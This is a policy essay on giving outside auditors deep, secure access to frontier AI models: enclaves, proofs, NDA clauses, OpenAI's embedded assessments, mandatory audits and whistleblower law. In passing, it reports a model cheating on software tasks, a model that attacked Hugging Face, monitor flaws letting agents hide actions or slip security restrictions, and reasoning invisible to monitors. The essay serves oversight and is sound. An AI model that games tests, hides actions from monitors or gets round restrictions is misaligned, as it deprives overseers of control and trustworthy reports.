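2. The chip signs a certificate containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software. (A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.) The developer and the auditor check both the signature and the fingerprint.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only the enclave can read them.
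4. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result, with a certificate that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the tests.

Engineers also call these certificates attestations, but a chip produces them, unlike a developer's attestation, which comes from its staff. If the developer also runs its public service in an enclave, a customer can get a certificate showing that an answer came from the audited model. This would make it much harder to pass off the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task as genuine.

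Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to cheat on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would reveal only the final result to the developer and the auditor. The hardware could also prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

Enclaves are close to practical use. By January 2026, OpenMined had tried them with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use (Brundage et al., 2026). *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The team, which included people from Google and OpenMined, believes this was the first time an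 enclave had protected both a frontier-class model and another organisation's private tests.

This is progress, but Flash Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025. Google's largest models are harder to run in an enclave because they need many chips working together. But cloud companies already have commercial reasons to improve the technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Microsoft runs language models in enclaves for customers, and that Anthropic has published a design for protecting users' prompts in a similar way.

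An enclave is only as trustworthy as its hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious problem if the developer owns the server. The auditor could ask for a neutral data centre, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights there and trust the same hardware to protect them.

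Enclaves work well for audits that ask a fixed set of questions and produce a score. They would have been much less useful to METR's David Rein, who presumably changed his plans as he learned more about Anthropic's monitoring system. A certificate also provides no evidence about a more dangerous model that the developer never put in the enclave.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor verify a test result without having to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which reveals nothing about them but makes any later change detectable. The developer then runs the test and computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the stated output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

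The developer has to run the computation, so it sees the auditor's questions, which an enclave would hide from it. It also has to do far more computing than the test requires. zkLLM, a system Haochen Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 3,000 runs would keep one machine busy for about a month, and frontier models are much larger. Newer systems may be faster, but Charnock and colleagues thought in 2026 that such tools would probably need to be more efficient before anyone could use them reliably at scale.

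The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What it hides | What it proves | Cost | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room or developer's machine | Little from the auditor, who can't take copies | Only what the auditor saw | Mainly staff time | Yes, though METR couldn't query the main model at OpenAI |
| Supervised queries | Weights, but not the auditor's questions | How the model behind the interface behaved | Low | Yes, often |
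| Secure enclave | Weights from the auditor, and tests from the developer | That a particular model produced the result, if the hardware is sound | Special hardware and set-up, with all parties online at once | A pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights from the auditor, but not tests from the developer | That the committed weights produced the result | Very heavy computing | Apparently none |

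For now, combining methods is usually best. An enclave could run the secret tests on a model, while a few auditors in a clean room read the training records and look for anything the tests missed. Cryptographic proofs are worth developing for parties that don't trust each other's hardware, such as rival governments, but auditors shouldn't wait for them.

### What arms inspectors can teach auditors

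Arms inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory can tell from the particles whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, without the operator having to explain how the centrifuges work.

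The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this kind of arrangement "managed access". A country under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off its computers. But if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is obeying the treaty.

AI audits should follow the same managed access rule, under which a company that restricts an auditor's access must offer a substitute. OpenAI may have had a good reason to stop METR from querying the model that attacked Hugging Face, since the model was plainly dangerous. But the rule would have required OpenAI to offer an alternative, such as having its staff run METR's queries on an isolated machine while METR watched.

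The comparison with arms control has limits, though. An inspector can count warheads without knowing their design, but an AI auditor may have to examine the very details the developer wants to keep secret, such as the number of loops in GPT-6 Astra. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, while a model that hides an ability may leave no trace that auditors know how to find. A country can't rebuild an enrichment plant quickly, but a developer can retrain a model or copy it to another data centre soon after the auditors leave.

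Arms inspectors also have a legal right to enter, whereas most AI auditors need an invitation. But even strong inspection rights can go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, yet no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### Deep, secure and timely access

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have rights closer to those of arms inspectors. Their paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. (They are separate from Charnock and colleagues' ALs, which describe only what an evaluator receives.)

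| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of queries, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to internals, with records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
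| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and software, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-4 is partly meant for agreements between countries such as the United States and China, which would each expect the other to cheat. The cost estimates are rough guesses, but even the highest is small for a leading developer. The information an audit would expose is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

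Brundage and colleagues use "deep access" to mean access to the company as well as to its models. Auditors should be able to read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and to interview staff. They should also see how the company used its computing power. If the records show a large training run that doesn't match any model the auditors know about, they can ask what it produced. This would help fill the gap that enclaves leave, although at the lower levels auditors would mostly have to trust the company's figures.

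Secure access has to protect both the developer and the auditor. Auditors use monitored devices and guarded rooms, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. They work in a test environment that the developer can't observe or influence. They should also have enough computing power and tools of their own. Goyal and colleagues' results support this, at least for questions about fairness, where more data and compute helped more than seeing the model's internals.

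Timely access means auditors get enough time to design and repeat tests, quick answers to follow-up questions, and new material whenever the system changes significantly. Each audit should specify the model version it covers and expire when an important assumption stops being true. Otherwise a company could keep citing a favourable audit after retraining the model.

When a developer refuses an auditor's request, the paper recommends quick mediation by someone independent. If the developer has no good reason for refusing, the auditors should draw an "adverse inference", treating the missing evidence as a bad sign. This may be the paper's most useful proposal, because it gives developers a reason to cooperate without forcing them to hand anything over. But it works only if the auditors can publish their conclusions and the developer can't easily replace them with more agreeable auditors.

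Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more and deeper audits. Still, the investigation at OpenAI fell well short of even the paper's lowest level, AAL-1. It lasted six days, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes at least a few weeks and includes queries to several versions of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. These could come closer to AAL-2 if the auditors can choose their own questions.

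## What auditors under NDA may publish

Auditors who can choose their own questions may still not be free to publish the answers. Before a developer shows outsiders its secrets, it has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. This is reasonable, but the developer also decides whether to let the auditor in, so it can ask for more control over the report than it needs to protect its secrets. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

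### The contract, clause by clause

The scope clause lists the models, documents and questions the auditor may examine. It also limits the report, because an auditor can't report on a system it never saw. A good contract therefore lets the auditor ask for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can request more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

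The contract must also define confidential material. NDAs normally exclude information that is already public or that the signer works out independently, but definitions otherwise vary a lot. A list of specified trade secrets leaves the auditor fairly free to publish, while a definition that covers all non-public information may include the auditor's own test results, since nobody else has seen them.

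Most contracts let the developer review the report before publication. The developer can use this time to correct mistakes, look for secrets and repair any weaknesses. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which was time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it in public. The contract needs a similar deadline, because otherwise a developer could delay a report by never finishing the repair.

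A right to redact lets the developer remove particular secrets from the report. A right of approval is much stronger, because it lets the developer block the whole report without giving a reason.

Attestation clauses cover what auditors learn in conversation. Apollo Research can't publish information from its talks with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule stops an employee's careless guess from appearing in a report as fact. It also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

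Conflict-of-interest clauses restrict who may do the work and which jobs they may take afterward. According to Reuters' sources, developers told evaluators that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals, and the two sides discussed banning staff from working inside two developers at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor can't take certain jobs.

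In financial auditing, cooling-off periods mainly protect the auditor's independence. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at that firm within the past year. AI auditors need this protection too, because a researcher who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to judge it leniently. But when few people can do the work, long cooling-off periods limit how many audits can be done. If a six-month ban followed each four-month assignment, an evaluator could examine barely more than one developer a year.

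Payment can also affect independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. However, Transluce hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, which requires OpenAI's agreement.

The last clauses set out who resolves disputes and whether the auditor may go to the government. NDAs usually allow disclosures that the law compels, for example under a subpoena, but an auditor relying on that exception has to wait until an official asks. US trade-secret law also protects individuals, including contractors, who confidentially reveal a secret to an official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't cover an auditor who wants to report a danger but doesn't suspect a violation.

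### Corrections, redactions and conclusions

Developers have good reasons to ask for some changes to a report and bad reasons to ask for others. Suppose an auditor's draft contains this invented passage:

> The monitor checks 40% of the agents' actions. It misses commands they send through the backup tool, so it probably would not stop a model trying to escape.

The developer asks for three changes. First, it says the figure should be 55%, based on its logs. This is a correction, and the auditor should accept it if the logs support it. Second, it asks the auditor to leave out the backup tool, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use it. This is a redaction, and readers would still learn that the monitor misses some commands. Third, it asks the auditor to write that the monitor "could be stronger" rather than that it would probably fail. The auditor should refuse this change because,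 although the new wording is true, it would let the developer control the conclusion.

Real requests can be harder to classify. If the developer redacted all of the second sentence except its final clause, the conclusion would have no support, and readers might dismiss it. Changes of tone and order can have a similar effect, since a weakness described in the opening paragraph alarms more people than the same weakness described on page 40.

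It therefore matters whether auditors can tell readers that a redaction affected the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 audits find a serious problem, and that developers quietly remove it from half of those reports. The public then sees 90 reports that mention no serious problem, but ten of them are misleading. If auditors can say when a redaction removed something important, readers can identify those ten and question the developers involved, though they still won't know what the problem was.

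### Three reviews at OpenAI

METR worked under three arrangements at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

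METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR also tried to estimate the length of the tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI let METR publish these somewhat unflattering findings, which suggests that its staff kept to the informal understanding. But nobody knows whether they would have done so if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

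The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was more ambitious. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, on the seven questions agreed in advance. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers, Mother Jones reports.

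OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and the two organisations changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and said this had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

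No contract required METR and Redwood to be so cautious, and a better contract would not have changed this, because OpenAI could still have refused the next investigation. Readers can't tell how much their caution softened the report, and METR and Redwood may not know either. But they deserve credit for disclosing it, since most readers would not have guessed it.

METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents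 could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

The evaluators had deeper access than in the June evaluation, but in one respect they had less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Secrecy made sense while the vulnerabilities were unpatched. But OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. With a description of the patched flaws, outsiders could find out whether other developers have the same problem.

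### From public pledges to private negotiations

For years, outside testing mostly meant querying a model before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. The Hugging Face breach drew attention to what models do inside a company, which these tests can't cover. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

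Later that month the two pledges became part of a wider but vaguer promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Each company promised to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess its safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could apparently comply by hiring a consultant who reported only to its managers.

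Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. All three requests were close to what Amodei and Altman had promised.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered less generous terms in private negotiations. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on the 5th. By the 8th, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have softened. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This seems to be a real improvement on the terms of the summer monitoring review.

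Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. A new evaluator might well reveal something sensitive by mistake, but a right to redact would prevent that. A right to approve the whole report gives Anthropic more control over new evaluators than over those it has worked with before, even though new evaluators have the least power to resist.

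The distinction may matter immediately. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it could block Faculty's first report. Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 to help large companies use Anthropic's models. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. To earn that trust, Faculty should explain in its first report how it keeps the partnership from influencing its work.

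### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The agreements differ in their terms and in what the assessors will examine.

Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

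The table gives the main terms. OpenAI has said that assessors may talk to relevant researchers and engineers when an assessment requires it, and may publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. The entries for METR and Goodfire are based partly on these general rules.

| Assessor | Access | Staff contact | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for agreed claims | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |
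| METR | Versions of the model saved during the run, with training, test and monitoring records | Relevant staff, as needed | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
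| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Relevant staff, as needed | Confidential information | Some findings as work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's six researchers will have four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 working days on site, compared with 18 for the three people METR and Redwood had for six days in the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will have time to follow up a surprising result, which was hardly possible in a two-day visit. OpenAI may still withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

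Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company whose main task is to help OpenAI's researchers fix their models would find it awkward to tell the public that the researchers had failed.

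### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Critics immediately complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with bad news might reasonably decide not to get in touch. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

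OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

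The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and OpenAI mainly responds by defending its decision to start small. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz is more positive. He welcomes valuable work by credible evaluators that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but insists that it falls short of the pledge. Both points seem fair, since a limited assessment can find real problems without fulfilling the pledge.

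Employee-like access might also be a poor standard. Few employees know everything, and developers restrict their most valuable methods to small groups. An auditor may need less access than an employee on most subjects but much more on one. A complete copy of OpenAI's Slack, for example, would expose many secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could instead let an assessor search the channels where staff discuss the model under review, and could report how many relevant messages it had withheld. The assessor would miss some things, but far fewer than it would without any messages.

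### What good terms would include

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, sets out seven design questions. They are a more useful test of the November agreements than a comparison with employees.

| Design question | What OpenAI's agreements provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly alignment and safeguards, in training and internal use | OpenAI has to agree to each assessment |
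| Information gathering | Models, records and some staff | No internal Slack messages |
| Duration | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Gaps between visits |
| Timing | Includes models still inside the company | A short visit may miss the riskiest training run |
| Terms of engagement | Transluce is unpaid, and OpenAI approves its staff | Terms differ between assessors |
| Disclosure | Public reports after redaction | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
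| Escalation | Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | No stated route from Transluce to a government body |

GovAI recommends that assessments cover at least three subjects: how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. In the summer review, METR and Redwood found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions, which shows why assessments should cover permissions. OpenAI's descriptions of the November assessments cover alignment and monitoring in more detail than permissions.

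GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Regular reports would make a developer's delays and refusals easier to see. They could also reduce the pressure that METR and Redwood described, because one harsh report in a long series would seem less like a betrayal. But auditors who work beside the same staff for years may come to share their assumptions, so evaluators would have to rotate their auditors. Because of rotation and cooling-off periods, continuous assessment would need many more qualified auditors than exist now.

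Developers and evaluators should settle the questions about disclosure and escalation first, and accept a modest scope at the start if necessary. Readers can allow for a narrow scope if the auditor describes it, but they can't allow for limits on disclosure that are kept secret.

Apollo has put most weight on disclosure. It calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. This is a good principle because it reveals almost none of a developer's secrets. A competitor could not use a statement that OpenAI withheld part of the training data and that Apollo is less confident as a result. Transluce will also record its working conditions, using AEF-1, a standard format published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare the terms different developers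 offer.

But meta-transparency can become a formality. If every report contains the same paragraph about confidential evidence, readers will skip it. An evaluator should say which conclusion a restriction affected and by how much. For example, it could write that it was 60% confident in a finding, and that seeing the missing records would probably have either raised its confidence to 90% or changed its mind.

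Apollo Research also bars staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. The rule on financial interests is plainly right, though it can't stop a researcher from hoping for a future job there.

### A finding that depends on a trade secret

The NDA's terms matter most when an auditor can't explain a danger without revealing a valuable method. The looped layers of GPT-6 Astra are a realistic example. Suppose Apollo had been working inside OpenAI before the press reported on the layers, and had found that part of the model's reasoning left no text for a monitor to read. That would be a strong reason to doubt one of the claims Apollo is now assessing, that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

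Under its present terms, Apollo could tell the public that such reasoning was not reliably detectable. OpenAI could ask it to remove the explanation because the architecture was a trade secret. Apollo could then say that a redaction had weakened the published evidence for its finding. Readers would have a clear warning but wouldn't know whether the cause was a mistake OpenAI could correct in a week or a design it meant to use in every later model. Other developers considering the same design wouldn't learn of the problem.

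The redaction might also fail to protect the secret, because an expert who read that some of the model's reasoning left no text could probably guess that the model looped. OpenAI might therefore ask Apollo to delete the finding as well as the explanation. OpenAI has agreed not to seek redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but here it would also have a commercial reason, and OpenAI and Apollo could disagree in good faith about which reason mattered more.

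Apollo's source would matter. If an engineer had mentioned the loops in conversation, Apollo would need an attestation from OpenAI or its own evidence. It might get that evidence by testing the model, but testing would probably take longer than hearing about the loops from the engineer.

Under Transluce's terms, by contrast, Transluce could have published no results about Astra before its release, because until then Astra would have been an internal-only model. This is the most serious weakness in its agreement, because outsiders can't test such a model themselves and may not know that it exists. Transluce would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a model's release over safety concerns. But if the committee did nothing, the public would have no way to find out that it had been warned.

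The same committee hears disputes. Transluce first raises them with its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee. The committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and that foundation would lose money if a rival copied the method, though the committee may still judge fairly. Transluce's published terms mention no outside arbitrator and no right to take the secret to CAISI or a state attorney general. An individual could rely on the protection in trade-secret law only if the design, or something OpenAI had said about it, might have broken the law.

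A better contract would let the auditor publish its conclusion, its confidence and the fact that a secret supports it, unless the conclusion itself would help someone cause serious physical harm. The auditor would give the explanation to a government body able to keep secrets. If the developer claimed that even the conclusion revealed too much, a specialist whom neither side employed would read both the conclusion and the explanation and decide within, say, two weeks whether the conclusion could be published. In Astra's case the developer would probably lose, because the public's interest in knowing that monitors could miss dangerous reasoning outweighs the value of hiding an idea that researchers had already published. The developer could still keep secret the details of how it trained the model.

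### What mandatory audits would change

No evaluator today can force OpenAI or Anthropic to accept such a contract. A law could, by setting minimum terms that an NDA couldn't override. It would also make audits mandatory, so auditors would no longer have to worry about deterring developers from inviting them.

Requiring audits is not enough, however. Under the Illinois law, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so it could replace a strict one with a more agreeable one. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor from an approved list and collecting the fee from the developer. The regulator might choose badly, but it would not have the conflict of interest that a developer has when choosing its own auditor.

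An AI law could copy two rules from financial auditing. If the auditor of a US public company finds a serious illegal act and the managers don't deal with it, the auditor must report to the board, which then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the Commission by the end of the next business day, and shareholders can't sue the auditor over what the report contains. The second rule is that auditors who can't get important evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI law would have to define serious danger as well as illegality, since a developer can build something very dangerous without breaking a law.

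Congress could set these terms for the whole country. The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and any competing bill should answer four questions for auditors:

- Who appoints the auditor, and who can dismiss it?
- Can an NDA stop the auditor from telling a regulator about a danger?
- Who decides whether a disputed redaction is necessary?
- Must the auditor publish its conclusions about internal-only models?

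How a law answers these questions matters more than whether it makes audits mandatory. If a federal law replaced the Illinois rule but left the answers to private contracts, developers could keep most of the control they have now.

Mandatory audits would have drawbacks too. More auditors would learn each developer's secrets, and some would be less careful or less skilled than the few groups that do this work today. A developer might also do only what the law required. METR and Redwood found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system with the help of its code, documents and technical staff. An inspector whom OpenAI had tried to keep out might have found less. A law should therefore set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more. It should also forbid developers from punishing an auditor for an honest report, for instance by ending its access to their models. The evaluators asked for that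 protection in their open letter, and they can't get it from a developer that is free to cancel the contract.

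## Employees who report risks despite confidentiality agreements

An evaluator who offends a developer can lose access, but an employee can lose a salary, valuable shares and, if they are on a work visa, the right to stay in the country. Yet employees know things that no auditor thinks to ask about. Redacted reports, government filings and audits all depend on what the developer chooses to write down or show, so when it leaves out something important, often only an insider can reveal it. For example, Anthropic left its most informative incident out of its August 2026 report, and somebody at the company must have known what it was.

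### Protected disclosures and leaks

A protected disclosure is one that an employer cannot legally punish, even if the employee has signed an NDA. It differs from a leak in who receives it, what it contains and sometimes why the employee made it.

Suppose a developer releases a model after finishing only two of the five parts of a virus test. An employee who reports this to the state attorney general has probably made a protected disclosure. If she gives a newspaper the same information, American law will mostly not protect her. If she sends the test questions to a rival firm, she is giving away a trade secret and may be helping someone make a weapon.

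Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong to be protected, so one with a grudge could still qualify. US trade-secret law is stricter, since the person's sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation. The bill's approach is better for safety, because an employee's resentment doesn't make an unfinished virus test any less dangerous.

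### What changed after the 2024 letter

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism and to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.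 They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI said it had already met the first demand by cancelling its non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements could penalise people who went to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, but it had not yet given Senator Chuck Grassley's staff the agreements they had asked to see, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). On 31 July OpenAI told five other senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except where both sides had made the promise (NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*). OpenAI did not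 promise in any of these statements to protect an employee who published confidential information about a risk.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Laws have since filled some of the gaps. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and the pending US federal bill, using the terms of the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

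| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat its purpose | Security lapses that could allow theft, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
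| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | The employer's own channel, and national or EU authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
| The public | No | If authorities fail to act in time, or the danger is imminent | No |

In all three, an employer can't use an NDA to take away the protection.

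SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few employees. An engineer on a product team who discovers a dangerous flaw is probably not covered, although California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so safety staff can report a developer for breaking its commitments even when no catastrophe seems likely. Unfortunately, this gives developers another reason to make those commitments vague.

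The EU rules cover the most people, but it is doubtful that a researcher in San Francisco could use them against an American employer.

The federal bill is unusual because it covers reports of weak security. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Under the bill, he could have asked for his job back, double back pay and damages. He would have needed to show only that his report contributed to the dismissal, but OpenAI could still have won by clearly proving that it would have fired him anyway.

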